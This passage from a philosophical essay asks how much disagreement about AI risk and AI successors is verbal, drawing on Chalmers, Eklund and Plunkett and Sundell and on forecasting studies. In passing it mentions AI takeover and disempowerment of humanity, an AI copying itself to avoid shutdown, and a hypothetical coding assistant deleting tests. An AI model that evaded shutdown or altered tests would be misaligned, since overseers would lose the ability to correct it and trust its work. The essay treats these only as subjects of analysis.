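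Chalmers uses an imaginary language whose only predicate is "tall" to illustrate how the method of elimination can fail. If its speakers couldn't use that word, they couldn't say anything relevant to a dispute over whether someone is tall. But they might have been disagreeing about how tall the person was, and a richer language would have let them say so. The method fails here because the language is too poor. Chalmers suspects that no richer language would help with moral words.

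### Bedrock disputes

Chalmers calls a substantive dispute a bedrock dispute if no other dispute underlies it, apart from disputes stated in closely related words. A bedrock concept is one that can give rise to such disputes. One dispute underlies another only if it helps explain what the other is about. For example, the dispute over moral responsibility may help explain what people disagree about when they argue over free will.

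Evidence doesn't count as underlying a dispute in this sense. Suppose I conclude from their behaviour that mice are conscious, and you conclude that they aren't because you doubt that they behave that way. Our disagreement about behaviour explains why we reached different conclusions, but whether mice are conscious is a further question, at least if Chalmers is right about consciousness. If we bar "conscious", we can still say "Mice have experiences" or "There is something it is like to be a mouse", but these hardly clarify the question. The same applies to whether AI successors would be conscious. Engineers could tell us everything about how the successors work and behave without giving us a simpler way to put the question.

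A bedrock dispute is therefore easy to mistake for a verbal one, since the parties to either may be unable to restate it. But only a bedrock dispute leaves something important unsettled once the parties agree on everything else. If two people can't agree on whether a vehicle is a car but know everything else about it, they already know everything worth knowing about it. Leila and Tomas still don't know whether to prevent the replacement outcome, even though they know everything else about it.

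The appeal to bedrock concepts gives stubborn people a way out of any verbal dispute. When somebody points out that nothing is left of the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is *really* an AGI, they can answer that "AGI" is bedrock. Chalmers says that people can give this answer only rarely, and "AGI" seems a poor candidate for a bedrock concept. Once we know what a system can do, how it does it and what effects it will have, it is hard to see what else we could want to know when we ask whether it is an AGI.

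Chalmers has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock, but he suggests several kinds of evidence. One is that a concept keeps turning up when we try to analyse others, while nobody can analyse it. Another is that people have looked for an underlying disagreement and haven't found one. A third comes from open-question arguments, which the philosopher G.E. Moore made famous. Whatever we are told about an action in non-moral terms, we can apparently still ask whether it is right. "This would produce the most welfare, but ought we to do it?" is a sensible question even for someone who thinks the answer is yes, whereas "He is an unmarried man, but is he unmarried?" is not a sensible question.

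### What might be at the bottom

His tentative list of bedrock concepts includes:

- consciousness, and perhaps particular qualities of experience;
- some moral uses of "ought", and some uses that concern what we ought to believe;
- some concepts from logic and mathematics, such as negation and existence;
- laws of nature, or what they make necessary;
- location and order in time;
- "I" and "now";
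- possibly explanation.

Nearly everything on the list is controversial. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can distinguish and report, and how it can think about its own thoughts, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. If he was right, the dispute over whether AI successors would be conscious is either about such abilities or about the word "conscious". Chalmers also mentions moral subjectivists who hold that no moral concept is bedrock. On their view, people who agree on all the non-moral facts and still argue about what is right are having a verbal dispute, because each is talking about their own preferences. Leila would be saying that replacement fits her preferences, and Tomas that it doesn't fit his.

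The subjectivist account seems to leave something out, because Leila and Tomas would still have incompatible plans. If Leila votes for the research programme and Tomas votes against it, they can't both get their way. Two people who disagreed only about whether to call a vehicle a car would have no such conflict, unless a law or contract depended on the word.

Chalmers's argument that bedrock concepts exist has two steps. He first observes that some disputes seem substantive although we can't state them without words from a certain family, such as moral words or words for experience. He calls these families bedrock. He then observes that within a family some words clarify others but not the other way round. If we disagree about whether an act was murder, it may help to ask whether the person ought to have done it, but asking whether it was murder doesn't help much if we disagree about whether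 the person ought to have done it. Similarly, asking whether a mouse is conscious can clarify whether it has visual experiences, but not the reverse. So each family seems to have one or more basic concepts at its centre.

A holist would accept the first step and reject the second. For the holist, the words in a family form a web, and we can start and stop anywhere in it. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against this and treats the idea of a most basic concept as a working hypothesis. The dispute over AI successors depends only on the first step. Whether "ought" or "good" is more basic, or neither is, Leila and Tomas need at least one word from the family to state their disagreement, and it doesn't matter much which.

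The existence of bedrock concepts would also limit Hirsch's test, which asks what each party's words would mean in a community that talked as that party does. Chalmers imagines two thoughtful, well-informed communities, one that says that only humans are conscious and another that says that flies are. An interpreter who wanted to make both communities right would decide that they mean different things by "conscious". But if the concept is bedrock, they may mean the same thing, and one of them may be wrong. The same could be true of two communities, one in which everyone thinks that people ought to make way for AI and one in which everyone thinks that they ought not to. Chalmers describes bedrock concepts as magnets, because people can think in very different ways and still end up with the same concept.

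### A community with another "ought"

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, doubts that we can take this for granted with "ought". His *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) restates a problem from his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. He starts from a concept's "normative role", which is whatever distinguishes its use from that of a purely descriptive concept. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the role of "ought" might include settling what to do when we deliberate and supporting criticism of people who act otherwise. Eklund asks whether two concepts could have the same normative role but apply to different actions.

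Suppose there are two communities, the Keepers and the Givers, who both use the word "ought" to settle their deliberations and to criticise wrongdoers. The Keepers' word applies to actions that preserve existing valuable things, and the Givers' word to actions that produce the most welfare. If we speak the Keepers' language, we can write the Givers' word as "ought*". It may then be true both that people ought to prevent replacement by AI and that they ought* to allow it. Neither community is mistaken about the AI successors or about its own word.

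The communities can't settle the matter by asking which concept they ought to use. The Keepers ought to do what they ought to do, but the Givers ought* to do what they ought* to do. If the Keepers find a reason to follow "ought", the Givers can find a reason* to follow "ought*". Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he borrows from Tristram McPherson.

We might say that one of the concepts is privileged, and Eklund asks what that could mean. If "privileged" is a normative word, then the Givers have a word "privileged*", and their concept may be privileged*. If it is descriptive, it doesn't seem to answer the question. If someone discovered that the Keepers' concept was simpler, or corresponded better to the deep structure of reality, a Giver could accept this and still wonder why that should decide whether humanity continues.

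This is a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself somehow favours certain actions. It isn't a problem for mere realism, his name for the view that some moral claims are objectively true, because a mere realist can accept facts about what we ought to do as well as facts about what we ought* to do. Many people who argue about AI successors seem to want something like ardent realism. Tomas, for example, wants to say that the Givers would be making a terrible mistake, and not only to be right in his own language.

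### Can "ought" have a rival?

The obvious reply is that the Givers' word must apply to the same actions as our "ought". Perhaps this is true of any word that people use, as we use "ought", to settle deliberation and support criticism. If so, the Keepers and the Givers have been talking about the same thing, and at least one community is wrong about it.

Eklund points out that some leading theories of meaning don't support this. On one kind of theory, a moral word refers to whatever property has the right causal connection with people's use of the word. On another, it refers to whatever best fits the beliefs people commonly hold about it. Communities with different histories or beliefs could therefore refer to different things. It is also mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could by itself pick out one set of actions rather than another. Even if it could, a third community might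 guide its life by concepts whose role differed slightly from that of "ought", and we could ask why we shouldn't use those instead.

Eklund nevertheless claimed in his 2017 book that an ardent realist is committed to the idea that normative role fixes what a concept applies to. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, rejects this claim, arguing that accepting the idea would do nothing to secure ardent realism and that the ardent realist can answer Eklund's challenge without it.

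Camil Golub offers a more practical response, which Eklund discusses at length. If the Givers' concept doesn't compete with ours, we can ignore it. If it does, we can argue with the Givers about ethics in the ordinary way and try to show that our claims are true and theirs false. In our example, that would mean going back to Shiller and Cohen. Eklund replies that something should explain why our claims are true and theirs false, and that the possible explanations lead back to the earlier difficulties. This is a fair point about ardent realism, but Golub's advice is still good for people who share a language, because they have no other way of finding out what they ought to do.

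Leila and Tomas do share a language. In a chapter for Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Eklund distinguishes the claim that people who argue about morality mean different things and talk past each other from the claim that there could be rival moral concepts, none of them privileged. The second claim could be true even if everyone who argues about AI successors means the same thing by "ought". So Eklund's challenge suggests that even if Tomas won the argument, he might not have shown everything he hoped to, but it doesn't show that his dispute with Leila is verbal.

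Eklund's challenge also seems to depend on something like Chalmers's bedrock. We can ask which concept of a planet is best because we can say in other words what we want the concept for. We can't do this with "ought", because any words we use to ask which concept to live by either belong to the same family or change the subject. Eklund calls such concepts "ultimate" in the same volume. If Chalmers's magnets work for "ought", there is a single concept at bedrock and a single question to answer, while Eklund thinks there may be several concepts and no further fact about which to follow.

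### What follows for AI successors

If "ought" is a bedrock concept that the Keepers and the Givers share, then they disagree about a single question and can't both be right. Definitions and forecasts won't answer it, so the two sides have to do moral philosophy, for example by testing whether Cohen's claim about valuable things holds in cases where nobody's own survival is at stake. A government that consulted only AI experts would neglect this moral question.

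If the two communities have different concepts, then their dispute over the sentence "People ought to allow replacement" is verbal in the strict sense. Each community could grant that the other's claim is true in the other's language. But the dispute would not be *merely* verbal, because they would still have to share a planet, and the Keepers would try to prevent what the Givers were trying to bring about. Eklund considers the suggestion that once people know what they ought to do and what they ought* to do, the remaining question of what to do calls for a decision rather than a belief. On this view, the Keepers and the Givers have a conflict of plans, and no discovery could show which plan was correct. They might still compromise, for example by leaving the Earth to people and other planets to the successors.

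The two views also differ about how much it matters that people in the replacement outcome accept it. Suppose they accept it because several generations of living with AI have taught them to guide their lives by "ought*". They are not deceived about anything, and by their own standards they are doing the right* thing. If they still share our bedrock concept, they could all be wrong, just as a whole society can be wrong about slavery, so their acceptance doesn't show that nothing is lost. If they have a different concept, they may have made no mistake. But that wouldn't give people today a reason to want the change, and they would have to use the old concept to decide whether to let it begin.

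## How much measured disagreement about AI risk is verbal

Leila and Tomas gave different probabilities of doom although they had the same forecast. Nobody knows how many real disagreements about AI risk are like theirs. One way to find out is to give people on both sides the same written definition of the outcome and see how far apart their forecasts remain.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

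*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a study of this kind, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or otherwise knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

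Both groups had to forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Unlike Ord's definition, this didn't require anyone to judge how good a future would be.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk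 more seriously, not because of anything the sceptics said.

Different definitions of "existential catastrophe" can't explain much of the remaining gap, because everyone used the same one. But that definition excluded some outcomes that worry people. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which counts only if it also leads to extinction or collapse. Leila and Tomas's disempowerment outcome wouldn't count either.

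The institute also made a verbal explanation less likely by choosing sceptics for their low answers to a fairly clear question about extinction. Someone who only sounded sceptical because they used "catastrophe" in an unusual sense would probably not have been invited. The study therefore shows that some disagreements about AI risk are almost entirely substantive, but not how common such disagreements are.

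### When the question changes

The institute also asked other questions about AI, and the two groups were much closer on some of them. These are the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
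| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force that determines the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The question about the next 1,000 years covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was only a third higher than the sceptics' on this question, but about 170 times higher on existential catastrophe by 2100.

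The participants disagreed about one clearly defined question and roughly agreed about another, so this doesn't show that the original dispute was verbal. But it does suggest how a verbal dispute could arise outside the study. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned forecaster argue about whether AI is "a grave threat to humanity" without mentioning dates. The sceptic may be denying that AI will destroy us this century, and might agree that it has a 30% chance of doing something terrible by the year 3000.

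The thousand-year question both added milder harms and allowed more time. The question about 60% of people dying helps separate their effects, because it describes a milder outcome than existential catastrophe but keeps the deadline of 2100. On that question, the concerned group's median was still 32 times the sceptics', and the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31. The extra time therefore probably did more to bring the groups' forecasts closer, though this isn't certain because only the thousand-year question covered low well-being. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, supports this explanation. It reports that the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

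The agreement on the thousand-year question may also be less useful than it looks. One person could answer 35% because they expect extinction by 2060, and another because they expect misery in the 2700s. The two would want governments to do very different things, so their agreement resembles a verbal one, even though no word in the question has two meanings.

The participants could state their main disagreements without the word "catastrophe". They disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to our extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

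Early evidence is unlikely to bring the sceptical and concerned groups together. One of the best tests Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would show before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

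*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) is a version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. In the institute's 2026 survey, as in 2023, people from different camps gave similar answers about when AI would become very capable, but the 2026 survey's AGI question didn't cover what would happen next.

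### Small changes of wording

Surveys can test the effect of wording more directly, by putting slightly different questions to different people. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Some respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. A third group answered the first question for the next 100 years only, and their median was also 5%.

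Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability can't really be higher than the first. Respondents to the two versions can't have defined the outcome differently, at least on average, because both versions described it in the same words. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely. A change of wording can therefore change people's answers without changing what any word means.

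The same survey found a much larger effect on dates. The median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how the second date could be 69 years after the first.

Even so, people who read the same question disagreed widely. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. Some of this spread may be verbal, since respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as severe disempowerment.

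Two questions that sound alike can have different numerical answers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, because you know of only one star, and 4/6 if asked whether a star *could* come up. Similarly, two people who know the same things about AI could give very different figures for "the risk" if one counts only the dangers they have good evidence for and the other counts every danger they can't rule out.

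### Nineteen thousand divergences

*Why They Disagree* studies what people say in public when nobody has given them a definition. The current version, dated 29 September 2026, uses language models to analyse nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on AI, and a third compared their summaries and made the final decision. The models then extracted the guests' conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

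Of the 209 conclusions found about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. They classified 7,526 pairs as incompatible, then searched for the premises that clashed.

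This produced 19,499 "divergences", which the study defines as incompatible claims about the same proposition. The models classed 12,761 of them as roots, meaning they would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. These numbers are large partly because the models used each conclusion many times, so a single optimistic remark could be compared with more than a hundred pessimistic ones.

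In an average pair, 40% of the roots were causal, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about current facts, 11% were about values and 4% were about definitions. Definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where they made up 10% of the roots, but that sample was small.

### Why the verbal share isn't 4%

The 4% figure doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is verbal, because people in a verbal dispute often don't mention definitions. When Ruth says that the assistant is misaligned and Colin says that it isn't, a language model that read only those two sentences would probably classify their dispute as factual. The requirement that both claims concern the same proposition should prevent this error, but it works only if the models detect that the speakers are using "misaligned" in two senses. The study doesn't describe any separate check for this.

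Its main example may contain a mistake of this kind. LeCun concludes that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligence cannot be controlled in the long run. LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer over several decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

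We can call AI *controllable1* if engineers can keep the chance of disaster very low, and *controllable2* if they can guarantee that no disaster will ever happen. The turbojet comparison supports only the claim that AI is controllable1, since jets do sometimes crash, and Yampolskiy's comparison supports only the claim that it isn't controllable2. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. LeCun could then reasonably call the yearly risk manageable, and Yampolskiy could reasonably say that we would never be permanently safe.

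The first root divergence the models identified in this example has a similar problem, because its two premises could easily both be true. LeCun's premise is that superintelligence will emerge gradually, and Yampolskiy's is that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with people who mean harm. They still disagree about something, because LeCun expects good AI systems to stop any that go rogue, while Yampolskiy thinks we would get no second chance. Their dispute is therefore partly verbal, although the models found no definitional divergence in it.

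The models can also make the opposite mistake. The investor Marc Andreessen says that claims nobody can test are speculation, not science. The models matched this with Yudkowsky's premise that an escaped AI could improve itself until it was smart enough to kill everyone, and called the divergence definitional. But Yudkowsky's premise doesn't define "science" or "speculation". The true verbal share could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

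Sorting guests into optimists and pessimists can also hide how much they agree. Four guests argued on the optimistic side that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died out. Two argued on the pessimistic side that machines would outlast biological humans and inherit the long-term future. These forecasts are nearly the same, and the two sides may differ about whether that future would be good, as Leila and Tomas do, or only about whether to call it a catastrophe.

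Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models extracted and accepted 196 out of 200 without reservation, which is good evidence that the models reported the guests' reasoning accurately. But *Why They Disagree* doesn't report a similar check of the divergences. In the existential risk debate, both of the first two models had found the final divergence in 74% of cases. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, since two models can easily misread the same ambiguous word in the same way.

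A simple remedy would be to have people apply the method of elimination to a random sample of the roots, going back to the interviews where necessary.

### A study that could measure it

Researchers could estimate how much disagreement about the probability of doom is verbal by randomly dividing a large number of people into two groups. They would ask both groups for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but give only the second group a written definition of the term and a date by which the catastrophe would have to happen. If much of the disagreement is verbal, the second group's answers should vary less.

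A natural measure is

verbal share = 1 − V_fixed / V_own

where V_own is the variance of the answers when people use their own definitions, and V_fixed is the variance when everyone uses the same one. The researchers should calculate both from log odds instead of percentages, because otherwise the difference between 0.1% and 1% would hardly count. If V_own were 1 and V_fixed were 0.64, the verbal share would be 36%. If the log odds were roughly normally distributed, the study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The institute's 22 participants would be far too few, but a survey as big as AI Impacts' would be more than enough.

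The definition shouldn't contain value-laden words like "desirable" or "potential", and the researchers should try more than one definition. The institute's results suggest that forecasts vary much less when the question covers a thousand years, so a single definition could give a misleading answer. Asking some people the same question again a month later would show how much of the variation is noise.

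The formula can also give a negative share. Suppose that pessimists tend to mean only extinction by "catastrophe", while optimists include any lasting harm. Both might say 10%, but their answers would move apart if they used the same definition. A negative share would be a sign of merely verbal agreement. To identify who was agreeing only in words, the researchers could ask everyone in the first group to write down what they had meant and then give separate probabilities for extinction, permanent disempowerment, willing replacement by AI and other outcomes. They could then work out what each person would have said under anyone else's definition.

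## Metalinguistic negotiation

Researchers can give everyone in a survey the same definition of "existential catastrophe", but some people would object to it. They may understand that the researchers are asking only about extinction and collapse, but think the term should also cover losing control to AI forever, even if people lived comfortably.

In what philosophers call a metalinguistic negotiation, people use a word in conflicting ways and, in doing so, press their views about how people should use it. The standard account comes from Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). They argue against the common assumption in philosophy that two people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words.

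### Saying and conveying

On this account, two people disagree when they hold rationally conflicting attitudes, such as contradictory beliefs or incompatible plans, even if they have never spoken. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about method, although Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born.

People can express a disagreement through the literal content of their words. If Petra says that the coding assistant never deleted any tests and Ruth says that it did, they contradict each other. Plunkett and Sundell call this a canonical dispute. In a non-canonical dispute, the literal contents are compatible, and the speakers disagree about something else that they convey. Suppose one student says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom" and another replies "No, there are two". According to a familiar theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least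 one", so both students have said something true. But the first has also conveyed that there is exactly one proton, which is false, and the second is rejecting that claim.

These students mean the same thing by all their words. To show that people can also disagree when they mean different things by a word, Plunkett and Sundell start from an observation by the linguist Chris Barker. Normally "Feynman is tall" tells you something about Feynman's height. But suppose you are at a party in an unfamiliar country, where you can see Feynman, and you ask what counts as tall there. If someone answers "Well, around here, Feynman is tall", you learn only that the local standard for tallness is no higher than his height, which you can already see. Barker calls this a metalinguistic usage, because the speaker gives you information about a word by using it.

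If another guest objects that Feynman isn't tall, the guests have a descriptive dispute about what the local standard is. In a normative dispute, people disagree about what the standard should be. For example, Oscar and Callie are cooking for the same party and have both tasted the chilli. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and no existing standard settles what counts as spicy in their kitchen. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy, so the choice of word affects what the guests will eat. Plunkett and Sundell reserve the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for normative disputes like this one.

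### A racehorse and a prisoner

Applying "tall" or "spicy" always requires a standard from the context, but people also negotiate over words whose meaning seems fixed. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a heated debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. In a simplified version, one speaker says that Secretariat is an athlete and the other denies it. Both know how fast he ran and what he won. But one consistently applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, which is some evidence that they mean different things by it. If so, each says something true. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that each also conveys that their own concept is the right one for the conversation, and that they disagree about this.

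Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what an argument is about from why people have it. A couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car, but they are still arguing about Subarus. Similarly, the speakers on the radio may be arguing about how to use "athlete" because they disagree about whether horses deserve the honour we give to athletes.

The stakes are higher when two people in a policy debate disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which covers inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other uses the US Justice Department's former standard, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each may be right by their own definition, but they still have something well worth arguing about. In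 a debate about how to treat prisoners, someone who denies that waterboarding is torture also conveys that the narrow definition is the appropriate one, and hence that there is nothing wrong with waterboarding in the relevant sense.

A negotiation can have a right answer. If a plant biologist and a chef disagree in a biology lesson about whether a tomato is a fruit, the biologist's definition is better because it picks out a more natural group of things, though the chef's has advantages in a kitchen. The same could be true of "misaligned". If AI systems with lasting goals fail in quite different ways from systems with badly designed rewards, engineers who want to predict failures have a reason to prefer Colin's narrow definition to Ruth's broad one.

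### How negotiations differ

Ten years later, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell 2023) described how these disputes vary in motive, audience, scope and kind of norm.

Speakers' motives range from cooperative to hostile. Two people opening a restaurant together may argue about whether to call their chilli "spicy" on the menu, but they want to agree, while the speakers on sports radio probably don't expect to. Others negotiate to browbeat an opponent, to show which group they belong to, to promote a view without having to defend it openly, or for fun, as when friends argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Matthew Shields objects that the torture example assumes both speakers are arguing in good faith. Plunkett and Sundell reply that their account never required good faith. A company that defines "AGI" generously to impress investors is therefore negotiating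 too.

Speakers may also care about different audiences. The restaurant owners are talking to each other, although their customers will eventually read the menu. The speakers on the radio may care much more about the listeners than about each other. When Gary Marcus complained that Jensen Huang had declared that AGI had arrived without defining it, he probably had more hope of influencing other readers than of influencing Huang.

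The scope of a proposal is the range of situations it is meant for. An estate agent and a young couple may settle what counts as a "walkable" neighbourhood only for this couple's search. Two city planners deciding whether the grass behind a dumpster is "usable open space" will expect to apply the same standard to later developments in their city. Two political theorists arguing about what "democracy" requires may want everyone to adopt their usage. Ruth and Colin could settle what "misaligned" means in one test report, or try to change how the whole field uses it.

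Finally, speakers may appeal to different norms. One may have a view about how people morally ought to use a word, and another about which use would best promote knowledge. Plunkett and Sundell point out that such speakers may not disagree, since both could be right. Suppose Colin wants to reserve "misaligned" for serious cases so that customers take warnings seriously, while Ruth wants to use it broadly so that engineers notice problems early. They could use the narrow sense in warnings and the broad one in bug reports. They disagree only if they are also asking which sense the company should use everywhere, all things considered.

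### Verbal without being merely verbal

Chalmers would call the dispute about waterboarding verbal if the speakers agreed about what waterboarding does to people and how wrong it is, because they could not state a disagreement about waterboarding without the word "torture". They could still disagree about how people should use the word, but Chalmers excludes such disagreements when he classifies a dispute. Plunkett and Sundell include them, because they ask whether the speakers disagree about anything at all.

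So the two verdicts are compatible. Chalmers also accepts that the dispute isn't *merely* verbal, because what a community calls torture may affect what it does to prisoners. Chao distinguishes merely verbal disputes from negotiations in a similar way in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and its Limits*. In a merely verbal dispute, the parties misunderstand each other, and once they clear this up, each accepts the other's way of using the word. In a negotiation, they understand each other but continue the dispute because they have independent reasons for wanting the word to mean one thing or the other.

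Chalmers's definition requires the parties to disagree about what a word means, so it leaves out disputes between people who agree about what "torture" currently means but disagree about whether to change that meaning. It would be easy to extend the definition to cover these disputes.

Chalmers also differs from Plunkett and Sundell in his advice, which is usually to set the disputed word aside. Plunkett and Sundell agree that this works well in a philosophy seminar, where people mainly want to find out what is at issue. In a political debate it may be a tactical mistake. People admire those they call athletes and condemn what they call torture, so anyone who gives up such a word may lose some of what they were fighting for. Since Chalmers accepts that labels can matter in practice, this is mostly a difference of emphasis.

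Chalmers differs more seriously from Plunkett and Sundell over moral words. When Leila and Tomas run out of other words and still seem to disagree about whether people ought to make way for AI successors, Chalmers takes this as a sign that they share a bedrock concept. Plunkett and Sundell don't think it shows that they share any concept. They adapt an example by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about two planets whose inhabitants use moral words differently. On Bob's planet, "morally right" means roughly "producing the most welfare", and on Chris's it means "in accord with Kant's categorical imperative". Bob says that it is often morally right to lie to make people happier, and Chris says that it never is. Each speaks truly in his own language, but even before they met, they had incompatible views about which concept should guide people's lives.

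But this explanation uses the word "should", and if Bob and Chris mean different things by that too, they are in the same position as the Keepers and the Givers. Plunkett and Sundell concede that basic words such as "good" and "ought" are the hardest cases for them, though they deny that disagreement proves shared meaning even in these cases. They count conflicting plans as a disagreement, so they could say that Bob and Chris disagree because their plans conflict. Chalmers would then have to show that Leila and Tomas share more than a question about what to do.

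### "This isn't about words"

The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that people in these disputes don't think they are debating the meanings of words. The speakers on the radio think they are arguing about Secretariat. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, Plunkett and Sundell (2021) grant that speakers may strongly resist the idea that their debate has anything to do with language.

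In 2013, Plunkett and Sundell replied that ordinary speakers cannot reliably tell whether they are conveying something literally or in some other way, since even linguists disagree about where to draw that line. Speakers can tell that they disagree, that the matter is worth arguing about, and that it bears on how to treat prisoners or season food, all of which fits the theory. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, their response to Cappelen, they add that speakers often disagree about horses or prisoners as well as about the word, and rightly care more about those disagreements. Chao's further explanation is that people start by assuming that others mean the same thing as they do, and often discover the difference only as the conversation goes on.

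These replies are convincing as applied to sports fans, but less so as applied to experts who have read each other's definitions and still deny that they are arguing about words. An expert's denial still isn't conclusive. "Waterboarding simply is torture" is more persuasive than "I'd like you to use the word 'torture' my way", so people who want to win the argument have a reason to deny that they are negotiating.

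Cappelen also argues that speakers can't negotiate over meanings because they don't control them. On many theories, what a word means depends on its history and the wider community. Chao replies that a negotiation directly changes only people's attitudes to a word, which may later affect how they use it and, indirectly, what it means. This seems enough for most purposes, since Ruth and Colin can agree on how to write their reports without changing what words mean in English.

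### Flat-Earthers and superintelligence

Another worry is that the theory may apply to too many disputes. If a dispute about Secretariat can implicitly be about the word "athlete", it is unclear why every dispute isn't implicitly about a word. Chao considers a college student who tells a flat-Earther that the Earth isn't flat. Someone could claim that they are negotiating over the word "Earth", since the student wouldn't apply it to anything flat.

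Chao calls this "blatantly wrong". The two contradict each other about the planet itself, including whether it has a 150-foot wall of ice round its edge. We can tell a factual dispute like this from a negotiation by asking whether speakers' use of the word depends on what they believe about the thing, or whether, as in a negotiation, what they say about the thing depends on what they believe about the word. People believe that bachelors are unmarried because they take "bachelor" to mean an unmarried man. But the student learned that the Earth is round from her parents or a textbook, not by learning the word "Earth", and that is why she wouldn't use the word for something flat.

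Chao's question is useful in debates about AI, where two people can say the same sentence for different reasons. Suppose both say that nobody could control a superintelligence. One says it because she wouldn't call a system superintelligent unless it could defeat every attempt to control it. The other has studied the proposed methods of control and expects them all to fail. If engineers built an extremely capable system and kept it under control, he would admit he was wrong, while she would say the system wasn't a superintelligence.

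Plunkett and Sundell also defend their theory by claiming less for it than critics suppose. They say they have rarely tried to establish that a particular dispute definitely is a metalinguistic negotiation. They only have to show that this reading is plausible to block the inference from real disagreement to shared meaning. But anyone who wants to diagnose a particular dispute has to show more than that the reading is plausible.

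### What a new label leaves unsettled

Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017) that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. In the waterboarding debate, for example, two officials could use "torture" in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether to waterboard a prisoner. And an official who had denied that waterboarding is torture might concede that it is, yet still recommend it on the grounds that torture is sometimes justified.

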